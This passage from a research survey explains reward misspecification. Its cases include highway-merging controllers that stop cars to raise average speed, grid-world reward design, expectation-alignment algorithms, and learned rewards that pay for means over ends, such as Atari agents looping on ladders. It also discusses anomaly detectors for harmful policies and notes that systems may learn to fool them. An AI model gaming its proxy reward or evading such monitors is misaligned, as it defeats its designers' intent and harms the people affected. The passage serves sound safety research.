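In the clearest example, cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and they go as fast as they can but slow down near the car in front. The AI system controls the acceleration of a few cars. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them. The researchers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

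Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road, so the highway traffic doesn't have to make room. This raises the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road are stuck.

Suppose ten cars have to cover a kilometre, nine on the highway and one on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises to (9 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 22.5 metres per second, which increases the proxy reward. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average journey takes (9 × 40 + 600) / 10 = 96 seconds, nearly twice as long as when it merges.

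Average speed and average travel time can both rise because travel time is distance divided by speed. Stopping one of ten equally fast cars lowers their average speed by only a tenth, but there is no limit to how long that car can be delayed. The proxy assumes that faster traffic gets people home sooner, which is true when all the cars speed up together but not when the system speeds up some cars by stopping another.

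A designer could have caught this error by checking whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together, since in this example they moved in opposite directions. But Pan and colleagues also found harm in cases where the correlation was clearly positive both early in training and at the end.

Two of the five failures occur because the proxy omits something people want, so correcting the designer's beliefs about cause and effect would not fix them. In the COVID simulation, the proxy leaves out political cost. The larger network imposes restrictions before infections are visible, which keeps both hospital use and average restrictions low but might anger the public. The diabetes proxy measures health risk, while the true reward is what a poorer patient would pay. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, but the larger network uses so much more insulin that its treatment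 costs more overall.

The researchers also chose the wrong rewards themselves, so the five failures in nine can't be used to estimate how often real designers make harmful mistakes. The networks were small and the worlds were simulated. Still, the experiments show that a proxy can look harmless at one level of capability and fail suddenly at a higher one, so a designer can't rely on extending the trend from smaller systems. Theorists have since studied when greater capability makes a wrong proxy worse.

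### Watching for abnormal behaviour

In real traffic or a real epidemic, people may be unable to observe the true reward in time, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise a harmful system from its actions alone. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a smaller network whose behaviour people had judged acceptable but not optimal.

At regular intervals during a run, the detector compares the probabilities that the trusted and unknown networks give to each action in the same situation. It measures the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. It then takes the mean or range of these differences over the run as a score for how abnormal the unknown network is.

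The table shows the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful network higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Wrong reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
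| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector was close to chance on at least one task. Two of the three were barely better than chance on the stopped cars, the most obvious failure to a human observer. Using the best detector for each task would give 71% or more, but a designer would have to know in advance which one to use. The samples were also tiny; the COVID task had six harmful networks and seven acceptable ones, so its percentages come from only 42 pairs.

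These detectors measure how unusual a network's behaviour is, but unusual behaviour may be good. A network that merges more skilfully than the trusted one will also act differently from it. The researchers acknowledge that a system trained to avoid setting off the detector may learn to fool it.

### Drawing the incentives

A causal influence diagram lets a designer look for problems in a system before building it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains the notation. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are the utilities it tries to maximize, and circles are chance events, meaning anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the system can observe when it makes that decision.

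Under the path test, a system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the system's decisions to a utility. Without such a path, the system either can't affect the thing or gains nothing by doing so. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y can depend on X.

For the health score, the square is the score and the diamond is its accuracy, which depends on the score and on next year's cost. Four circles stand for the patient's need, access to care, last year's claims and next year's cost. Need and access both have arrows to the claims and to the cost. A dotted arrow runs from the claims to the score. Outside the calculation of accuracy, the score has another effect, because it influences who gets a place in the programme and so affects their later health:

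score → place in programme → later health

No arrow leads from later health to accuracy, so by the path test the software has no incentive to improve anyone's health. A designer could discover this without any patient records. If the programme changes next year's cost, there is also a path from the score through the programme and the cost to accuracy. Software that developers kept retraining on its own results could then become more accurate by making patients' costs easier to predict. Whether it would do so depends on numbers that aren't in the diagram.

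The traffic example has a similar problem. A path runs from the controlled car's acceleration, through whether it merges, to the speed of the highway traffic and the average speed, so the system may have an incentive to control merging. Commute time has no arrow to the reward, so nothing in the objective stops the system from making commutes longer.

### When the diagram contains the designer's mistake

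The developers of the health score would probably have drawn a different diagram. They believed that cost reflected need, so they might have left out access to care and made need the only cause of cost. They might also have put the benefit to patients in the diamond, since that was their goal. In that diagram, need leads to claims, claims inform the score, the score determines which patient gets a place, and that patient benefits. The developers would have seen no problem, because benefit lies on the path.

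Their mistake is leaving out the arrow from access to cost. Leaving an arrow out of these diagrams is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while a drawn arrow still allows the effect to be zero.

A false arrow causes a different problem. Suppose the engineer in the office puts warmth in the diamond and draws an arrow to it from the valve, although the heat pump has replaced the boiler. By the path test, the controller might then open the valve in order to warm the room. The test can't reveal that the room will stay cold, because it relies on her arrow being correct. Everitt and colleagues say clearly that the diagrams encode the modeller's assumptions about causes.

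More data may not settle which causal diagram is right. In a 2020 commentary on the health score, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain that many causal models can produce the same data set. They advise modellers to use experiments and expert knowledge, and to state their assumptions about anything they can't observe.

They also recommend testing how much the conclusions depend on those assumptions. In the example with $2,000 per condition, a patient who receives only a share a of the care they need has 1/a times as many conditions as a fully treated patient with the same costs. That is 11% more if a is 0.9 and 25% more if a is 0.8. A developer who had thought of access to care, even without measuring it, could have done this calculation and seen that a modest gap in care would seriously distort the score.

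The same limit applies when designers use diagrams to choose a remedy. Ward and colleagues consider systems that learn from human feedback and so may earn more reward by changing people's preferences. A path-specific objective removes the path through those preferences, which giving the human an AI adviser does not, by calculating the reward as if the system's actions had not affected people's preferences. To calculate this reward, the designer needs a correct causal model of how the system's behaviour changes what people want.

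### What each method has to know already

An audit like the one at the hospital needs a measure of the intended outcome that is separate from the objective, so it would have been impossible in an office with no thermometer. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and diagnoses as well as costs. They could discover that the score was wrong without a theory of why, but they did have to decide to compare patients by race. The software was in wide use before they audited it.

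Anomaly detection doesn't require measuring the intended outcome while the system runs, but it requires an example of acceptable behaviour that someone has already judged against that outcome. It suits a system whose behaviour changes suddenly, as that of the larger traffic networks did. It would have been useless for the health score, which had no such sudden change. A hospital looking for a trusted score to compare it with would probably have picked another one that predicted cost.

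A designer can use a diagram first because it requires no outcomes or examples, but the designer has to know the causal structure. A diagram may be most useful for showing other people what the designer assumed. A doctor or health economist shown a diagram with "need" as the only cause of "cost" could have objected at once, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

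## Defining the error by what the designer believes about the system, 2023–2024

Other people can read a causal diagram and object if it is wrong, but most people who write reward functions leave no such record. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose researchers explained how they chose their rewards. In all eight, the researchers picked quantities to reward and adjusted them by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. Of the ten papers the study examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function and its associated settings, so readers of the other nine could not have checked the assumptions behind those papers' rewards.

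### What thirty experts rewarded

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people go through this process. They gave 30 participants an hour each to train a simulated agent. More than half were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course on it. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

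The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go to the water and drink. A game lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so drinking helps the score only by allowing the agent to eat.

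Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have copied the score, with 1 for "not hungry" and 0 for "hungry", because every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of them "shaped" the reward, adding hints to steer the agent's learning. This is the study's closest measure of how often people reward a means to the goal, but it is inexact because a participant could also shape the reward by punishing hunger.

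In 53% of cases, the best policy under the participant's reward was not the best policy for the game. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. This works when the food is three steps from the water, but when it is nine steps away, the agent earns more by staying at the water and going hungry, which gives it 0.5 points per step.

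By a rough calculation, the trip to the food loses points on average. If the agent reaches the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 5 extra points. It then loses about 5 points walking back, at 0.55 for each of the nine steps it spends hungry and thirsty. Such a trip would roughly break even, but on about three trips in five the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

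Someone who tested this reward only on the easier layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, would have seen nothing wrong. In that layout, 83% of the participants' rewards worked, but only 47% also worked when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who treat a written reward as evidence of the goal rather than the goal itself.

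The main cause of these failures was how participants thought about reward. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its reward over the whole game, so that a small reward it can collect forever may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for. The participants misjudged what an agent would do with their numbers, unlike the engineer, who was wrong about what her valve does.

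Trial and error can also tie a reward function to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions with the discount factor set at 0.99 and again at 0.8, and found that the two rankings were almost unrelated. With one reward function, an agent spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger over 2,000 training games at 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. A reward function tuned this way depends on a belief about the system itself, and an update to the training software can make that belief false.

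### Hints that do no harm

Designers have a good reason to shape rewards, because a system that earns something only when it succeeds may take very long to learn anything. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and adds this bonus whenever the system moves from s to s′:

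F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the office engineer rewards warmth and adds a hint in which Φ is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut. With γ at 0.9, the hint adds 0.9 to the reward when the valve opens, subtracts 0.1 for each further step it stays open, and subtracts 1 when it shuts. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero over an unlimited run, whatever the controller does and whatever the valve is connected to. When the heat pump arrives, the hint may slow learning, but it can't make opening the valve more rewarding than keeping the room warm.

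Designers can also check a reward before they use it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour. The measure could reveal the flaw in a reward for drinking all day once somebody compared that behaviour with eating. In the office, the result would depend on what the engineer saw. If she compared two records that listed only valve positions, she would prefer the one with the valve open, and the reward would appear to agree with her perfectly. According to the paper, the measure can mislead when people's stated preferences don't reflect what they actually believe, but the engineer's preferences would accurately reflect a false belief.

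### Two models of one task

Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, include the designer's beliefs in the definition of the error. They call their framework Expectation Alignment, which is also the title of the version published at NeurIPS. In an earlier paper, *Goal Alignment*, they argued that most research on wrong objectives dealt with the difficulty of writing reward functions and overlooked a more basic cause, the gap between the behaviour people expect and the behaviour they get.

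The framework uses two descriptions of the same task, called domains. A domain is a Markov decision process without its reward function:

D^H = ⟨S, A^H, T^H, γ^H, s₀⟩

D^R = ⟨S, A^R, T^R, γ^R, s₀⟩

D^H is what the human believes about the robot and its surroundings, and D^R is the domain the robot uses, which the framework treats as correct. They share the states S and the starting state s₀ but may differ in the available actions A, the transition model T and the discount factor γ. In the office with the heat pump, an open valve warms the room under T^H but not under T^R.

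The framework also represents the human's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1. "Keep the room warm at least 90% of the time" becomes ⟨{warm}, ≥, 0.9⟩, "never flood the kitchen" becomes ⟨{flooded}, =, 0⟩, and "visit the loading bay at some point" becomes ⟨{loading bay}, >, 0⟩. Sreedharan and Mechergui don't claim that people think in such numbers.

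People may struggle to write this list in full, even if it seems simpler than a reward function. The list could be very long, and people leave out whatever they think can't happen. For example, someone who believes that a robot can't jump onto the table won't forbid it from doing so.

The two central definitions are these:

- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the human thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations in D^H.
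- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if, in D^R, at least one of the best policies for it breaks at least one expectation.

The engineer's points for the open valve are human-sufficient because in her model an open valve always produces a warm room. They are misspecified because in the real office the controller can earn all of them while the room stays cold. The landlord who rewards a low heating bill has not made this error, because he expects a low bill and gets one. The definition therefore gives the same result as telling the designer the truth and seeing whether she changes the objective.

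The words "at least one" make the test strict. A controller that opens the valve and also runs the heat pump earns the same 600 points as one that leaves the heat pump off. The reward still counts as misspecified because it does not favour the warm room.

The definition of human-sufficient also depends on which policies the human thinks the robot might choose. Most of the failed rewards in the experiment by Booth and colleagues fall under this part of the definition, because participants could be right about the food and the water and still predict the wrong behaviour. Sreedharan and Mechergui's definition covers both kinds of false belief, but not simple slips, such as a bug in the code that calculates the reward.

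### Can one reward work in both models?

Sreedharan and Mechergui say that it no longer makes sense to speak of the designer's "true" reward function, because the one she wrote does exactly what she wants in her own model. According to their Theorem 1, for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. In those cases, a designer who writes a reward that looks right to her is bound to fail.

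Their example in the published version has two switches. In an office version of it, the engineer believes that the left switch warms the room and the right switch leaves it cold, but the wiring is the other way round. The controller presses one switch and the task ends. The reward looks right to the engineer only if pressing the left switch earns more, but it works in the real office only if pressing the right switch earns more, so no pair of rewards can do both.

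This contradiction arises only because the engineer has to reward the act of pressing. The published version attaches each reward to a state and an action taken in that state. The end states, "room warm" and "room cold", allow no action, so she can't attach a reward to either. If she could assign 1 to a warm room and 0 to a cold one, the best policy would be to press left in her model and right in the real office, and the room would end up warm in both.

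The preprint attaches rewards to states and sketches another case, in which the robot has to visit one of two groups of states. In the human's model, the second group is dangerous because the robot may slip from there into a forbidden state. In reality, the first group is the dangerous one. This case doesn't rule out a single reward either, because equal rewards for the two groups, plus a large enough penalty for the forbidden states, would send the robot to the safe group in each model.

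Both versions only sketch a proof. As worded, the theorem is also true for an uninteresting reason, because it doesn't require that the robot be able to meet the expectations. If nothing in the office produces heat, for example, every reward function fails.

A more interesting version does hold, even with rewards on states. Suppose a delivery robot has to visit both the kitchen and the workshop. A lift takes it to one of them, and on each step after that it can stay where it is or cross to the other room. The designer thinks the lift opens into the kitchen, but it opens into the workshop. She sets a fixed reward per step for each room:

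- In her model, the robot is certain to leave the kitchen only if the workshop pays more.
- In the real building, the robot is certain to leave the workshop only if the kitchen pays more.

If both rooms give the same reward, staying put is as good as moving, so in either model some optimal policy misses a room. Every reward that satisfies the designer therefore fails in the real building, although the robot could easily visit both rooms.

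She could avoid this by including in the state a record of where the robot has been. A reward for having visited both rooms would then work wherever the lift opens. Sreedharan and Mechergui mention this technique for expectations about the order of visits.

The theorem is true, but how much it matters depends on what the designer can reward. There may be no reward that works both in her model and in the world if she can reward only the levers or the robot's present position, but there often is one if she can reward the outcome she wants. This is a strong reason to reward outcomes where a sensor can detect them. It also weakens Sreedharan and Mechergui's conclusion that the theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward that suits both the imagined and the real environment. In the example with the switches, such a reward exists. The harder problem for inverse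 reward design is finding it when the designer has rewarded a switch and the system doesn't know what she believed about the wiring.

### Asking only about conflicts

If the designer's beliefs are available to the system, it can infer her expectations from her reward. Sreedharan and Mechergui wrote an algorithm for a simple case in which she requires the robot to visit some goal states and avoid some forbidden states. They assume that she correctly works out the best policies in her own model.

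The algorithm starts with the best policies for her reward in D^H. She accepted that reward, so none of those policies can enter a state she wants to forbid, and every state that none of them visits is a candidate forbidden state. All of those policies must also reach her goals, so every state that all of them visit is a candidate goal. Both lists contain the states she cares about, along with many she doesn't.

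The algorithm then looks for a policy in D^R that visits every candidate goal and avoids every candidate forbidden state. It does this with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let x(s) be how often the policy visits state s, and let d(s) be the amount by which it breaks the requirement for s. The program makes the sum of all the d(s) as small as possible, where

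x(f) − d(f) = 0 for each candidate forbidden state f

x(g) + d(g) ≥ ε for each candidate goal g

and ε is a small positive number. If every d(s) is zero, the robot has a policy that meets all the requirements, and it asks nothing. Otherwise it asks the human about the states where d(s) is positive. It drops the requirements she doesn't care about, makes the others compulsory, and tries again until it finds a policy or runs out of questions.

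The second condition uses ε here, but Sreedharan and Mechergui print 0. With 0, every policy would meet the condition, so the robot would never detect that it had missed a goal. Their text makes the intention clear and the correction is easy, but the guarantee depends on that correction.

Suppose the office controller's states are "start", "valve open", "heat pump running" and "room warm", and the task ends when the room is warm. In the engineer's model, opening the valve leads to a warm room, and running the heat pump wastes a step. The best policy for her reward opens the valve at once. The method therefore identifies "room warm" as a candidate goal, although her reward has no term for warmth, and "heat pump running" as a candidate forbidden state.

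In the real office, the controller can't warm the room without the heat pump. To resolve this, it needs to ask the designer at most two questions: whether the room has to get warm, and whether the heat pump has to stay off. If she says that the room has to get warm and the heat pump can run, the controller opens the valve, which has no effect, and runs the heat pump, which warms the room. Inverse reward design could not reach this result when it assumed she had the real office in mind.

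### The grid experiments

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. In each, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and the researchers made the human's model by slightly altering the real one:

- Walkway: the robot can easily reach some squares by a movable walkway, but the human doesn't know about it.
- Obstacles: the human is wrong about the obstacles.
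- Four rooms: the human may think that the robot can't use certain doors.
- Puddle: the human may be wrong about where each type of ground is.
- Maze: the human may be wrong about which paths are open.

They used four grid sizes for each kind and five random layouts for each size. For comparison, they ran a modified version of inverse reward design that asks no questions. It gives a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative reward to every candidate forbidden state, and then finds the best policy for that reward. These are the averages for the largest grids:

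| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time, in seconds | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm asked few questions compared with the 121 squares of an 11 × 11 grid. On the smallest grids, it averaged three questions or fewer. An older query method, which looks for side effects the user might mind, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

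The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative than it looks because the modified version leaves out the original's main step, calculating how probable each possible true reward is. Both methods in the table start with the same lists of candidate states, but only one can ask about conflicts. The last column therefore shows the benefit of asking, but gives little evidence of how the full version of inverse reward design would have performed. The modified version was much quicker, at under a second per grid, though its times exclude producing the lists.

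The zero violations that Sreedharan and Mechergui claim for their method also follow from how they set up the test. The simulated human answers from the true list of expectations, so her answers are always correct, whereas a real engineer would answer from her beliefs. If the controller asked whether the heat pump has to stay off, she might say yes because she thinks it wastes electricity and heats nothing. The controller would then report that it can't meet her expectations. This might prompt her to check the pipework, which the original controller would not have led her to do, but the room would still be cold.

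The algorithm also needs the human's model as an input, and Sreedharan and Mechergui rely on other research for ways to learn it from people's behaviour. Someone who already has that model could compare it with the real one and tell the human about every difference. The algorithm would still save her time if only two or three of hundreds of differences affected the result.

The problem is harder when the designer has no concept of the thing she is wrong about. In the framework, her model can be a simplified version of the robot's, in which several real states count as one. If the engineer has never heard of the heat pump, "valve shut, heat pump off" and "valve shut, heat pump on" are the same state to her, so asking her about that state can't distinguish between them.

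The appendix relaxes the assumption that the designer predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly. She may instead expect any policy that is good enough. A state then joins the forbidden list if at least one such policy avoids it, and the goal list if at least one visits it. This is more realistic, but the lists grow, and the robot may have to ask more questions.

### Stops the user thought unavoidable

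In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), including Sreedharan, drop the requirement that the system know exactly what the person believes. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She would like to see the river and the city centre on the way, but she doesn't say so because she doesn't know about the metro and assumes that every route involves crossing the river and walking through the centre. The system sends her by metro, so she doesn't see either place.

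In her model, the river and the centre are bottlenecks, states that every path to the goal passes through. Tulli and colleagues assume that any unstated stop is a bottleneck in the user's model. The system starts with a set of models she might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats them all as possible stops.

The set of possible models may be infinite, because transition probabilities can take any value. But a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not how likely they are. The system can therefore replace each uncertain action with one certain action for each possible result, which leaves a finite number of models to check. To test a state, it puts a large penalty on that state and a small reward on the goal. If the best policy's total reward is still positive, the policy can reach the goal without passing through that state, so the state isn't a bottleneck.

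The system next works out which combinations of stops it can include, and asks about the rest. Suppose the possible stops are the riverside, the centre and the market, and roadworks have closed the riverside. If the system asks about the riverside first, it needs only one answer. If the tourist doesn't mind missing the riverside, the system can include the other two stops without asking, and if she insists on it, no route will work. If the system asks about the market first, it will still have to ask about the riverside. Tulli and colleagues sketch a proof that asking about unreachable stops first minimises the expected number of questions, as long as each answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

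In simulations on 4 × 4 grids, this strategy needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a baseline called Query-All. On 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, and no fewer than the baseline in the fourth. Each figure comes from only three runs per configuration, and on the larger grids the system spent more than five minutes narrowing down the possibilities. The version that Tulli and colleagues published in March 2026 adds a small study with users who are not AI experts. It also states more openly the assumption that users answer truthfully and always recognise an unstated goal when the system asks about it.

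The system does not need to know the user's exact model, but the method is useful only when somebody can narrow down what the user might believe, for example to a few common misunderstandings about a city's roads. If the system allows for every possible belief, then for any state there is some model in which the only way to the goal leads through that state. Every state becomes a possible stop, and the system has to either visit them all or ask.

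The method would also miss the error in the office. The tourist named her destination but left out things she wanted on the way, whereas the engineer named only a step towards what she wanted. In her model, the room becomes warm after the valve opens. The method looks for bottlenecks only between the start and the stated goal, so if she states "valve open" as the goal, its questions would never cover warmth.

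## Learned objectives take over people's beliefs about cause and effect, 2025–2026

The office engineer and the participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment chose the numbers in their reward functions themselves. Developers of large AI systems often leave this step to a learning algorithm. They show people, called raters, pairs of examples of a system's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the models trained with this method or variants of it. The raters then become the designers, although they never see the reward function that their answers produce.

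### From choices to a reward function

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, explains the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. A rater sees two clips, each a short stretch of behaviour. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for the steps it shows, and the method assumes that the rater picks clip h over clip h′ with probability

P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of h − score of h′))

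If two clips have rewards of 3 and 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the first 88% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that she will pick each clip half the time. The rewards aren't known in advance, so the learning algorithm adjusts them until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the system to collect the learned reward.

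The formula allows for careless raters, but it assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning and compares two clips that stop mid-game. Neither clip contains a win, so both should score 0 and she should have no preference. But she will probably choose the clip in which her side captures the queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. The algorithm can't attribute her choice to a win, so it learns a reward for capturing queens. Christiano and colleagues had already found in 2017 that their learned rewards reflected what raters expected to happen later.

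### A small reward for the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake conflation. They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V\* if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Here V\* is the value of each state when the system follows the best policy, counting only reward above or below the long-run average. The constants c (which must be positive) and k change the scale of the proxy without changing which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy is simply the value function.

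Their example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. To illustrate, suppose a patient needs repeated treatment. Being at home is the common state, the unpleasant waiting room is the means, and the treatment, which does a lot of good, is the end. At each step at home, a system acting for the patient has a 1-in-100 chance of getting an appointment if it tries. Once the patient is in the waiting room, the system can send them on to the treatment or keep them there. After the treatment, the patient always goes home.

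| State | Average steps per cycle | True reward | Proxy reward | Value, compared with home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home (common state) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting room (means) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Treatment (end) | 1 | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |

The best policy goes through the whole cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The proxy differs from the true reward only in giving the waiting room 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the waiting room earns 1 per step. A system that maximises the proxy therefore never leaves the waiting room, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

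The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, but a β of just over 0.06 is enough to keep the patient in the waiting room. If the other two rewards stay the same, the system stops at the waiting room once the reward for being there exceeds about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for treatment. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs with any degree of conflation, however small, if the end is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

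They trace the failure to two features of the environment: the system can't visit the most rewarding state often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but low reward. The hints that Ng, Harada and Russell devised avoid this problem because the rewards they add cancel out over time, whereas a conflated reward gives the system more for every step it stays.

### The learned reward equals the value people assign

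Marklund and colleagues then show how the usual method produces such a reward. They assume that a rater judges a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards before the last state and the value she assigns to that state. That value includes everything she expects to follow.

Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, one leading to state s and the other to state s′. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips, so it cancels, and the rater's choice depends only on V(s) − V(s′), the difference between the values she assigns to the two states. The algorithm models her choice as depending only on the rewards in the clips, and therefore on r̂(s) − r̂(s′). With unlimited data, it can match her choices exactly by making the two differences equal.

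The learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, and the algorithm can give each state any reward (Theorem 2 of the paper). With longer clips, the algorithm learns some mixture of reward and value instead.

For the patient, the learned rewards would be 0 at home, 18.6 in the waiting room and 19.8 for treatment. The full cycle would earn (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38 per step, while staying in the waiting room would earn 18.6 per step. According to Theorem 3, with a 1-in-100 chance of an appointment, the system would stay in the waiting room if the treatment were worth more than about 1.01.

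### When the raters are right and when they are wrong

The raters in this example have no false beliefs. They know that the waiting room leads to treatment, and they value it correctly. The harm comes from the algorithm's incorrect model of why they chose as they did, so teaching them more about clinics would not change the result.

Raters can also be wrong about cause and effect. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their proof of Theorem 2 doesn't require the values to be correct, so under the same conditions the learned reward would include the raters' mistakes.

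Suppose the office controller learns from raters who compare two clips. Both start with a cold room and a shut valve. The valve opens in one clip and stays shut in the other, and the room is still cold at the end of both. The raters believe that an open valve will soon warm the room, so they value the open-valve ending 2 points more and choose it 88% of the time. The algorithm therefore gives "valve open, room cold" 2 more points than "valve shut, room cold".

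If the office still has its boiler, the raters are right. The controller may open the valve more often than it needs to, but the room can at least get warm. If the heat pump has replaced the boiler, the raters are wrong, and the controller earns points for an action that doesn't warm the room. The raters make the same choices in both cases, so a developer can't tell from those choices alone which heating system the office has.

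Something similar could happen with a language model. A rater who compares two answers about back pain doesn't see whether either one works, so she chooses the advice she believes will work. Training then rewards the model for giving that advice, whether or not it helps. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers single steps between states the algorithm can score separately, but the rater's choice depends on her beliefs in the same way.

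### Evidence from arcade games

The clearest real examples come from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for finishing only once, but it can collect the learned reward for the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

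Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand washing, for a minute at first and then for longer periods. If developers learn a reward from choices between therapists' transcripts, that reward will probably credit the short exercises. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so the system may repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The researchers expect that a provider would notice this and fix it, but the system might repeat some other intermediate step instead.

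The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of the true reward and the value function. The arcade games therefore fit the idea of conflation without satisfying the definition. The results from these games show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

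### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy had proposed a remedy the year before in which the algorithm learns a reward function r and a value function V from the same choices. It scores each clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of r over the clip's steps plus V at its final state, and adjusts both functions until the scores fit people's choices.

The algorithm can tell the two apart because r counts at every step, while V counts only at the end of a clip. Suppose a rater compares two clips that both end with the valve shut and the room cold. In one, the valve was open for a while, but the room visibly stayed cold throughout. She expects the same thing to happen next in both, so that expectation can't affect her choice. If she likes open valves for their own sake, she will choose the clip with the open valve, and if she only wants warmth, she will have no preference.

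Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two conditions. First, a reward function must be able to express the rater's long-run preferences. Second, she must judge each clip by imagining how events will continue under some policy and transition model. Under that policy and model, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run, but the transition model can be wrong. If r and V fit all her preferences between clips, the reward function r then ranks long-run outcomes as she does.

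They tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One had accurate beliefs. The other thought the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

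That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, and learning was even slower when the researchers made the simulated values larger. It was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state. The simulated people also chose by exactly the formula the algorithm assumed, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but not that real people choose this way.

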